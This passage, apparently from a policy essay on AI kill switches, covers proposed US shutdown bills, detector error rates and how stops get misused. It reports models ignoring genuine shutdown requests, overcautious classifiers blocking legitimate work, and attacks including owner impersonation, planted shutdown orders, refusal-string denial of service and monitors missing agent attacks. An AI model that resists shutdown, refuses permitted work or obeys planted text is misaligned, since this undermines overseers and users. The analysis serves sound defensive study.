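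The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would get no direct access to a developer's servers and no universal switch, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

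A company's petition would not suspend the order, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would automatically fail. The bill gives users no right of appeal. The clinic would receive notice of the order where practicable, but would depend on the provider to challenge it. That dependence is probably acceptable for a few days during a real emergency, but a provider might decide that one small customer isn't worth a court case.

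The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Fable 5 case and the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill may not have allowed an order in either case, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion probably covers a demonstration by Amazon's researchers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face also began in a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

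In the second case, one can reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached the open internet are no longer in one. But Homeland Security's lawyers shouldn't have to argue about this during an attack, and Congress could easily make the text clearer.

By late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. His Democratic colleagues had elected him caucus chair, so he would have more influence over the party's agenda from January.

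### Rival proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a switch but let the companies control it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that on 16 September he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could delay action. One senator's objection is enough to defeat such a request, so the outcome is little evidence of how many senators support the bill.

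The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary, rather than Homeland Security, order a stop. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This could allow a stop before any incident. But the power applies to development, so halting the training of the next model would not stop a session running on the current one.

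Other proposals are at an early stage. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask NIST to develop ways for organisations to find and control AI agents. This could help the clinic's administrator more than a federal shutdown power would, since she can't stop an agent she doesn't know about. Feldgoise and colleagues also point to a kill-switch bill from Representative Tom Kean and to California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September. The state announced that order as a way to "advance the creation" of an AI kill switch, which suggests that it doesn't have one yet.

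### Arguments over federal power

Lieu and Moran argue that nothing requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. They add that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The June case supports them on this point, since the government gave no public standard for its decision and Anthropic itself asked for a statutory process. A bad statute could be worse than none, but under a statute a company would at least know which office to petition and by when.

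Supporters also think a guaranteed stop would help AI companies commercially. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares it to a car's brakes, which allow people to drive faster. The clinic might well trust an agent with more of its work if it knew somebody could always stop it. Beall's argument favours reliable stop controls, but companies can build those without giving the government the power to order their use.

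In support of the bill, Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Kennedy's bill would also require one, so the poll doesn't show that 86% of voters want Homeland Security to have the final word.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says it is "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and much more likely that the government would use it wrongly. He also expects companies to do only what the law requires, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

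Thierer is right about speed. Officials can't order a company to halt its agents until somebody has worked out whose agents they are, and in July OpenAI worked that out only four days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. A federal order would be more useful against a danger that lasts for weeks. This is a reason to value the duty to build controls above the power to order their use, because a company with controls can act before officials order it to.

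His worry about a low common standard is less convincing. Perez found that no frontier developer's safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running. Since August, OpenAI has been writing rules for pausing agents in its own tests, but companies don't compete much on how they stop models, so a law would have little competition to damage. A minimum requirement would probably raise the standard at most companies, even if a few of the best did no more than comply.

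Writing about kill-switch proposals generally, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who gives the order and what the company must do, but much less clear about when an order would be justified. "Loss of control" includes a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which could describe an escaped cyber agent or an email assistant that reorganises a folder nobody asked it to touch. The proportionality requirement would limit the response to the email assistant, but the Secretary would initially decide what was proportionate.

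### Seven instruments out of forty

Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey contained a binding requirement about stopping an AI system, and none gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards and when the system may run again. The survey covers different kinds of document, so the count doesn't show how many countries have such a law, and one strict statute may matter more than several voluntary frameworks.

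Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, but only when a government agency requests it. In the United States, Perez found no AI-specific instrument that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. State laws instead require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it.

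Perez wants lawmakers to require a stop mechanism at every point where someone can halt an agentic system, and to create an emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on. He would also give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether a system should be stopped. H.R. 9917 would meet some of these demands by requiring companies to maintain their own controls, preserve the model and its operating data after an order, and submit to an audit of their compliance. But it sets no expiry date for an order, whereas an emergency order under the Clean Air Act can last at most sixty days.

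## How often each trigger fires wrongly or fails to fire

An automatic stop takes effect before anyone has confirmed that something is wrong, so the case for it depends on how often the detector is right. A detector can score well in tests and still be wrong about most of the sessions it stops, because very few sessions break a rule.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider runs 1,000,000 sessions, and 100 of them break a rule. Its detector catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. The provider then stops 95 sessions correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about 9% of its stops are correct. Five sessions that break the rule continue.

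This result depends heavily on how common breaches are. If 1,000 sessions broke the rule, the same detector would make 950 correct stops and about 1,000 false ones, so nearly half its stops would be right. If only ten sessions broke it, fewer than 1% of the stops would be right. Accuracy on a test in which half the cases were harmful is therefore a poor guide to how many of a provider's stops will be mistakes in ordinary use.

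A second check can greatly reduce wrongful stops. Suppose a slower classifier re-examines the flagged sessions, keeping 95% of the true flags and clearing 95% of the false ones. About 90 correct stops and 50 false ones remain, so 64% are correct, but the provider now misses about ten breaches instead of five. The calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the words "confirm your password", the second will clear far fewer of the clinic's honest emails.

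### When a wrong stop is worth risking

A provider might reasonably accept even the 9% figure if the harm is bad enough. The rule for setting a policy classifier's threshold also applies here. A stop is justified when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, where *H* is the harm averted, *C* is the damage done by a wrong stop, and *p* is now the chance that a flagged session is harmful. Dividing both sides by *pC* gives *H*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*. The right-hand side is the number of false stops for each correct one.

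With 95 correct stops to 1,000 false ones, *H* must exceed about 10.5 times *C*. After the second check, it need only exceed about 0.55 times *C*. A milder response also lowers the threshold. If a pause averts the same harm, and a mistaken pause does a tenth as much damage as wrongly ending the session, *H* need only be about 1.05 times *C*, even without a second check.

The formula treats all flagged sessions as equally suspicious, although real classifiers score some much higher than others. It also counts every wrong stop as equally bad, although ending a chat may annoy one user and hurt another who is in crisis. *H* has to be the harm the stop actually prevents, which is close to zero if the user can open a new chat and carry on. A pause prevents as much harm as ending the session only if someone suitable reviews the session before it resumes.

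### What refusal rates measure

Anthropic has published figures for its policy classifiers on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in shadow deployment, where it scored traffic without blocking anything.

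Both numbers count every flag, right or wrong, so neither is a false-positive rate. At 0.05%, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags. If 100 of the million exchanges broke the rule and the system caught them all, the other 400 flags would be mistakes. The figures also mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they don't show how often a classifier would wrongly flag the clinic's email about passwords.

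To look for missed triggers, Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack the newer system for more than 1,700 hours. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence that no single attack defeats the whole system, but weaker evidence that the system blocks every harmful answer.

Providers also cause some false triggers on purpose. In its June post on restoring Fable 5, Anthropic said it sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks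 or months.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut the number of switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic says the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests. If so, most of the earlier switches prevented no harm. The same error rate would have been much harder to defend if the classifier had ended sessions instead of switching models.

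Making a safeguard visible may also increase its false positives. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas it could target invisible ones more narrowly, with "very few false positives". When it made its restriction on language-model development visible, it told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. But a low error count is less trustworthy for a hidden safeguard, because users can't report a block they don't know about.

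OpenAI has given less precise information about its false triggers. *Cyber Safety*, its page for developers about GPT-5.3-Codex, says that it reroutes suspicious cyber traffic to an older model and expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". OpenAI accepts that legitimate work will sometimes trigger the rerouting. Affected users can regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity, and OpenAI plans to check individual requests rather than whole accounts in most cases.

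A false flag can affect more than the request that caused it. When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, repeated suspicious activity may lead OpenAI to limit access for one of the business's users or for the whole organisation. The limit can last seven days unless support staff lift it sooner. If a software company served fifty clinics through one account, a mistake about one clinic could leave all fifty without the assistant for a week.

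### One action or a whole session

The same problem arises when an agent takes many actions in one session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the agent's riskier actions in place of a human. A fast first stage flags any doubtful action, and a slower second stage re-examines the flagged actions.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
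| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of false flags, as in the invented example. It keeps about 96% of true flags for synthetic leaks but only 89% for real cases, which are few and come from Anthropic's own staff.

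A 0.4% error rate per action can add up over a session. If an agent made 100 checked calls and the errors were independent, there would be a one-in-three chance of at least one false block. Anthropic acknowledges that this would be a serious problem if each block ended the session. Instead, the agent gets the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the software stops the model and asks the user. If there is no interface for asking, the software ends the process.

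This seems about right for a classifier with these error rates. It is accurate enough to refuse an action without asking, but ending the session should take repeated evidence. Three blocks in a row are stronger evidence than one, but not overwhelming, because the classifier may make the same mistake each time on an unusual but legitimate task.

The misses also show that software can't always infer what a user wants. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Someone who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the manager's instruction to clear her backlog leaves it unclear what she agreed to regarding the supplier.

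The classifier does much worse when the user's instructions are deliberately unclear. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones. The testers chose hard cases, so these aren't rates for ordinary work. But when an instruction is ambiguous, the agent should probably ask the user what she meant rather than rely on a classifier.

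### Detecting a leak before it happens

A privacy detector can also cause an unnecessary stop when it identifies the data correctly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 of the clinic's 1,000 attachments contain a patient number. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 190 attachments correctly and about one wrongly. But if only two of the 190 are going to the wrong person, the other 188 stops will interrupt proper care. To avoid those stops, the software also has to check where each attachment is going.

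Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tried to predict leaks from the sequence of an agent's actions. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending an email after reading the file may expose its contents. Their monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. It converts this record into a risk level, then looks up how often agents doing the same kind of task went from that level to a violation within a few steps. If that probability is above a set threshold, the monitor intervenes.

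In a test on 72 simulated runs, 38 of which ended in a violation, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps early, and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A simpler monitor, which flagged any use of a network tool or any code run with sensitive data, caught 17 violations and wrongly flagged 19 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and wrongly flagged 13 safe runs. When shown the three most recent actions, it caught 22 violations (57.9%) but wrongly flagged 16 safe runs (47.1%).

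About 90% of the monitor's flags were right in a test where more than half of the runs contained a violation. If it kept the same error rates across a million sessions, 100 of them with violations, it would catch about 95 violations and wrongly flag about 118,000 safe sessions. The test included only 34 safe runs, so the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

Much of the monitor's success may also come from detecting the type of task. Across all 357 runs in the study, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about the same as the monitor's rates.

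Some of the "violations" may have been harmless too. The labels came mainly from rules about which tools and files the agent used, and the monitor uses similar rules to assess risk. Neither set of rules covers the body of an email, so an agent that removed the patient's details before sending one could still be counted as having leaked them. A prediction several steps ahead of a leak is a good reason to warn the manager, but this study doesn't justify ending her session based on one.

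### Guessing a user's age

ChatGPT's age prediction mistakes adults for minors and minors for adults on a very large scale. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active. It then applies protections without ending the session. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026), the system uses the safer settings when it lacks enough information. This should reduce the number of teenagers it treats as adults but restrict more adults.

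ChatGPT's age-detection system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate among them would affect about 12 million. Adults wrongly given a teenager's settings objected that proving their age would invade their privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

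When OpenAI mistakes an adult for a minor, the error is reversible. OpenAI keeps the account active, tells the user what has happened and removes the restrictions if she proves she is 18 or older. This makes it reasonable to restrict an account on a weak guess, but not to lock the user out until she produces an identity document, because she would lose access to her work and past conversations.

Later safeguards can fail even when a system predicts someone's age correctly. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, designed to alert parents when a child may be in serious danger. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Testers posing as teenagers discussed harming themselves or concealing an eating disorder, in some cases for an hour, and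 the linked parent received no alert.

The group wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes these problems. A handful of staged conversations can't show how often alerts fail, but these contained explicit statements on accounts already linked to a parent, so the software had little to guess. An alert to a parent can also do harm if it is wrong or if the danger is at home. A message offering help to the teenager would do much less harm, so the software could show one on weaker evidence.

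### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and made 42,000 reversals. In the previous six months, Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts. The campaign group No AI Lockout reproduces the company's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for that earlier period.

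The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11%. It had been about 4% in the second half of 2024, according to figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). We can't tell from the totals whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people or its reviewers became better at finding them.

Reversals amount to only 0.4% of the bans in early 2026, but the share of mistaken bans may be higher, because the owners of about 96% of banned accounts didn't appeal. Some of them presumably knew they had broken the rules, and others may have made the accounts in bulk and lost nothing by abandoning them. But an honest user may not know that she can appeal, or may find it easier to switch to another provider. To appeal, Anthropic requires her to log in with the banned account and complete a form, which she can't do if an intruder has changed her login details. A reviewer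 may also uphold a mistaken ban, and some appeals may still have been pending when Anthropic published its count.

If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The 42,000 reversals are close to a minimum, although a few may reflect leniency rather than error. The counts also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported country or breaking other terms, so they don't measure the accuracy of any one detector. A provider could get a much better estimate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of all bans.

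### Attacks that monitors never catch

The hypothetical detector misses only 5% of breaches, but monitors can do far worse against an agent that hides its actions. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The system missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

If each attack had a 50% chance of being detected on each trial, the system would almost certainly have caught nearly all of them at least once in ten trials. The 20 it never caught were therefore probably missed for systematic reasons, not by chance, and running the same monitor again would do little to catch them. A second check needs different evidence. For example, if the first check read only the agent's reasoning, the second could examine its actions.

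The results come from Anthropic's risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't show that half of real attacks succeed. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which are now fixed.

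Monitors can miss fewer attacks when they have better information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave its monitoring classifier more context, including whether a repository was public. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld. On the withheld set, the classifier caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

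### How well people catch mistakes

A false user stop usually does little harm, because the manager can press Stop, look at the draft and let the agent continue. If an interruption would do her a hundredth of the harm of a bad email, then by the formula she should stop the agent whenever she thinks the chance of a bad email is above 1%. The danger is that she won't suspect anything, or won't act on her suspicion, like the riders who walked past the escalator button at Davis station.

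Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command when software asks them to approve it. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they thought was a coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

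The gap is hard to explain away, but the experiment probably understates how well people would do with their own work. The testers worked in a practice environment, where a mistake couldn't hurt them. The researchers also chose clearly dangerous commands, which suit a classifier much better than the manager's supplier email would. This part of the study measured only missed triggers, so it doesn't show how often each side would have stopped something harmless.

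Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm. Still, the result is in the same direction as the experiment's, and it is a good reason not to treat a click on "Allow" as proof that a person has checked anything.

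People pay more attention to requests worth thinking about. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Some of those rejections surely reflect a change of mind about the task rather than a safety concern, but they show that people read plans. The manager would be more likely to notice the reply to her supplier in a list of forty planned emails than in the thirty-first of forty identical pop-ups.

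## How a stop can be misused

Detectors stop sessions by mistake, but people can also stop them on purpose, for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The supplier, for example, might want the clinic's agent stopped until a payment deadline has passed. Perez calls this wrongful activation and, in the case of escalators, attributes it to the fact that anyone present can stop them. The obvious remedy is to give the switch to fewer people, but those few may misuse it too, and their victims will find it harder to resist. Which danger is greater depends mostly on how much a single stop can halt.

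### A stranger with the owner's name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes researchers' attempts to manipulate AI agents that had access to email, files and the chat service Discord. One researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent detected that the account's user ID hadn't changed and refused its orders.

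The researcher then opened a new private channel. The agent had no record there of its earlier suspicions and judged the speaker's identity mainly by name and tone. It complied with an order to shut down. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

Shutting down an agent is less harmful than deleting files or changing the administrator. An owner can restart a halted agent, but she may not be able to recover deleted files, and a new administrator can lock her out. A harness can therefore accept weak proof of identity for a pause, but it should require strong proof for deleting files or changing the administrator.

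On Discord, proving who the owner was could have been simple, because each account has a fixed user ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID in the agent's standing instructions so that it can check the ID in any channel. It would be safer still for the harness to compare the IDs before a message reaches the model, because the wording of a message can't affect a comparison made by ordinary software.

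An agent that also takes orders by email or phone needs proof of who sent them that works outside Discord. One option is a second factor, such as a code on the owner's phone. Another is a cryptographic signature. The owner's device signs each order with a private key that never leaves the device, and the harness checks the signature with the matching public key. A stranger using the owner's name can't sign a new order without the private key.

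Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study is a collection of cases, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

Authentication also doesn't help when an outsider alarms the real owner into stopping the agent. In another episode, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages. Although nobody planned that shutdown, someone could deliberately provoke one in the same way.

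An agent can also misuse a switch on an outsider's behalf. One agent in the study followed rules in a shared document that an outsider could edit. After the outsider changed the rules, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the chat server, including some of the researchers. It had the power to remove them, so checking its identity would not have revealed a problem. An agent that can stop other people's sessions should take its rules only from sources outsiders can't edit.

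### Obeying impostors or ignoring operators

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stop for the right person. They took recordings of agents working on software tasks, cut each one off partway through, added a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the request's signature checked. The agent's instructions already included a fingerprint of the operator's key. The signature covered the request, the task and the time of issue, so nobody could reuse an order from one task to stop another.

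The main experiment covered seven models and 63,000 tests, and every request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 1.4% of tests based on real developers' sessions. They failed in 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

The researchers had also run smaller tests without signatures, in which the same requests arrived as plain text. They then planted a request in the files and database results that the agent read during its task, as an attacker might. The request falsely claimed that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, so the agent was not supposed to stop.

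| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check available | Stopped for a planted request, no check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
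| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When the models had no way to check who sent a request, most were bad at either obeying the operator or refusing impostors. Gemini rarely ignored the operator but usually obeyed an impostor. Qwen never obeyed an impostor but ignored almost half of the operator's requests. DeepSeek had the best balance, so the trade-off isn't absolute.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how easily planted requests fool Gemini and Grok. The planted request used the wording that models obeyed most readily in genuine requests, whereas the refusal rates are averages across six wordings. Each model also received only 32 planted requests.

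The signature check may explain only part of the improvement in compliance. The researchers introduced it alongside instructions on how to respond to a shutdown request, and those instructions could have helped on their own. Every signature in the main experiment was valid, and the planted requests appeared only in the tests without signatures, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when the check finds a forged signature. Checking was optional, and on Terminal-Bench few of the responses that called a request suspicious had used it. Some models kept working even after the check confirmed the order, which is a problem of resisting shutdown rather than verifying who ordered it.

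These risks are a good reason not to let the model decide who may stop it. The harness can verify the operator's order and halt the agent directly, regardless of how the model interprets the request. It can also label text from files and emails as material to work on rather than instructions. A sentence planted in that text might still cause the model to abandon the task, so the harness should report an unexplained halt to the owner and let her resume the task.

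Halting on any message that looked like a stop order made sense for an agent like Summer Yue's, which kept deleting emails. That default should apply only to messages from the user's own account. If it applied to everything the clinic's agent read, anyone who could email the clinic could stop the agent.

### Text that halts the agent reading it

Until this year, a web page could make some Claude models refuse by including a test phrase. Anthropic had published the phrase so that developers could check whether their software handled refusals properly, but it also worked when a model read it in somebody else's text. Frichette records in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

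Some people used the phrase to keep the model away from their writing. aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, described putting it in web pages so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read them. clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, complains that the agent's session ended every time it fetched its Wikipedia talk page because somebody had put the phrase there. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, but it is plausible because anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page.

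Olejnik, an independent researcher, pointed out a more serious misuse. If a company uses a model to review documents or code, somebody could submit a file that ends the review before any checks run. The clinic's supplier could have used this to protect a padded invoice. A harness should count an interrupted review as unfinished, not as a pass.

Fixing one phrase doesn't solve the general problem, because safety filters can also react to text that their developers never intended as a trigger. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) found short, harmless-looking text that made Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, block over 97% of a user's legitimate requests. This attack is hard to carry out, because the attacker must know the classifier's internal parameters and be able to alter the user's requests. But an agent that reads the web constantly takes in text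 written by strangers. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such text can keep an agent's safety filter busy for so long that the agent stalls, and that capping the filter's time either lets risky actions through or blocks legitimate users.

A provider can't estimate this risk from the share of ordinary sessions its classifier flags. A classifier that stops one ordinary session in a thousand by chance may stop nearly all of one person's sessions if somebody deliberately tries to trigger it.

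### Halting text as a defence

In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) studied halting text as a protection for websites. A site's owner puts the text on a page in the hope that an agent will read it and stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, sends agents to test sites with harmful tasks such as collecting people's personal details. They compared a direct command, a legal warning, a string of characters found by automated search, and AutoGuard, a text they developed by trial and error against several models.

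At best, AutoGuard stopped 98% of the malicious runs that reached it, with an agent that ran on Grok-4.3 and could see images. On average across all the agents, AutoGuard and the direct command each stopped a little under half, the legal warning stopped 23%, and the character string stopped 4%.

The benchmark also included 250 legitimate tasks. With no halting text on the page, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of them. The direct command cut this to 1%, the legal warning to 2%, and AutoGuard to 22%. The character string interfered least with legitimate tasks, but it also stopped almost no malicious agents.

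Suppose 100 of every 10,000 agents that visit a shop are malicious. At the benchmark's rates for GPT-5.2, AutoGuard would halt about 50 of them and ruin about 5,600 honest visits. Those rates assume every agent reads the text. The researchers ensured this by always putting it on the second page the agent opened.

The defence is also weakest against the people it is meant to stop. When the researchers told the malicious agents in advance to ignore halting text, AutoGuard's success rate fell from 57% to 16%, and the direct command's fell from 63% to 8%. Somebody planning a crime can easily add that instruction, but an ordinary shopper won't think to, so the defence will stop her agent instead.

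Lee and colleagues present AutoGuard as a starting point for research and acknowledge that every text they tested also stops honest agents. They suggest that site owners put such text only where the most harm is possible, such as on payment or account pages. They would prefer an authenticated channel through which a site could tell agents what they may do. An honest agent could then skip the forbidden steps and finish the rest of its work. Malicious agents would presumably ignore the channel, so a site would still need ordinary access controls.

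### May a site turn an agent away?

The courts have begun to consider what a site owner may refuse. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the assistant in its Comet browser, which shops in users' Amazon accounts at their request. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm, Amazon alleged that the assistant's requests looked like ordinary browsing, that it sent private account information to Perplexity's servers, and that it continued to access the site after several demands to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's reply that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

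In March 2026, a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, holding that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. The injunction never took effect because Perplexity appealed. The Ninth Circuit reversed the judge's decision on 4 August (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or California's equivalent. The court reasoned that the federal law "contemplates access by a person".

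The court also thought that an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and hold back a new technology, according to Retail Insight Network. It limited its ruling to the evidence so far, so Amazon could still win with more evidence. Amazon's failure to get an injunction doesn't oblige it to give the assistant access.

Both companies had a point. Amazon has to protect its customers' accounts, and it can't do that well if an agent passes itself off as a person. But the customers had chosen the assistant, and a shop that can exclude every agent can exclude those that find better prices elsewhere.

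A site owner has a good claim to control what happens on the site. It can refuse an agent's requests, limit their rate, or require the agent to identify itself. It has a much weaker claim to halt the agent. If the supplier doesn't want the clinic's agent on its ordering page, it can block the agent from that page. If it plants text that shuts the agent down, it also stops replies to patients who have nothing to do with the supplier. Such a stop might be justified against an agent that is attacking the site, but the KILLBENCH results suggest that halting text is a poor way to single out those agents.

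### A privacy complaint that kept growing

Sometimes the person demanding a stop has a real grievance. In another test that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. When one of them complained, the agent offered to remove that researcher's name. The researcher, who was testing how far the agent would go, dismissed each remedy as inadequate and asked for a larger one.

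The agent removed researchers' names and details from its stored memory, then agreed to leave the chat server and refused to help its other users. It would not delete its entire memory file. Its owner ended the episode with one message telling it to stay.

The complaint was fair and justified removing the names, but it didn't entitle the researcher to take the agent away from everyone else. With a remedy fixed in advance, such as removing the complainant's data and pausing further posts about them, the researcher would have gained nothing by pressing for more. A fixed remedy is easier to enforce in a harness than in a model trained to help people who are upset.

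Others may invent the privacy rule. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes planted text containing made-up privacy or compliance requirements, which lead a model to politely explain the procedure instead of answering. A privacy stop should therefore depend on conditions the deployer has set. If a document merely says it is confidential, the model should at most ask the user about it.

### When the right person has the wrong reason

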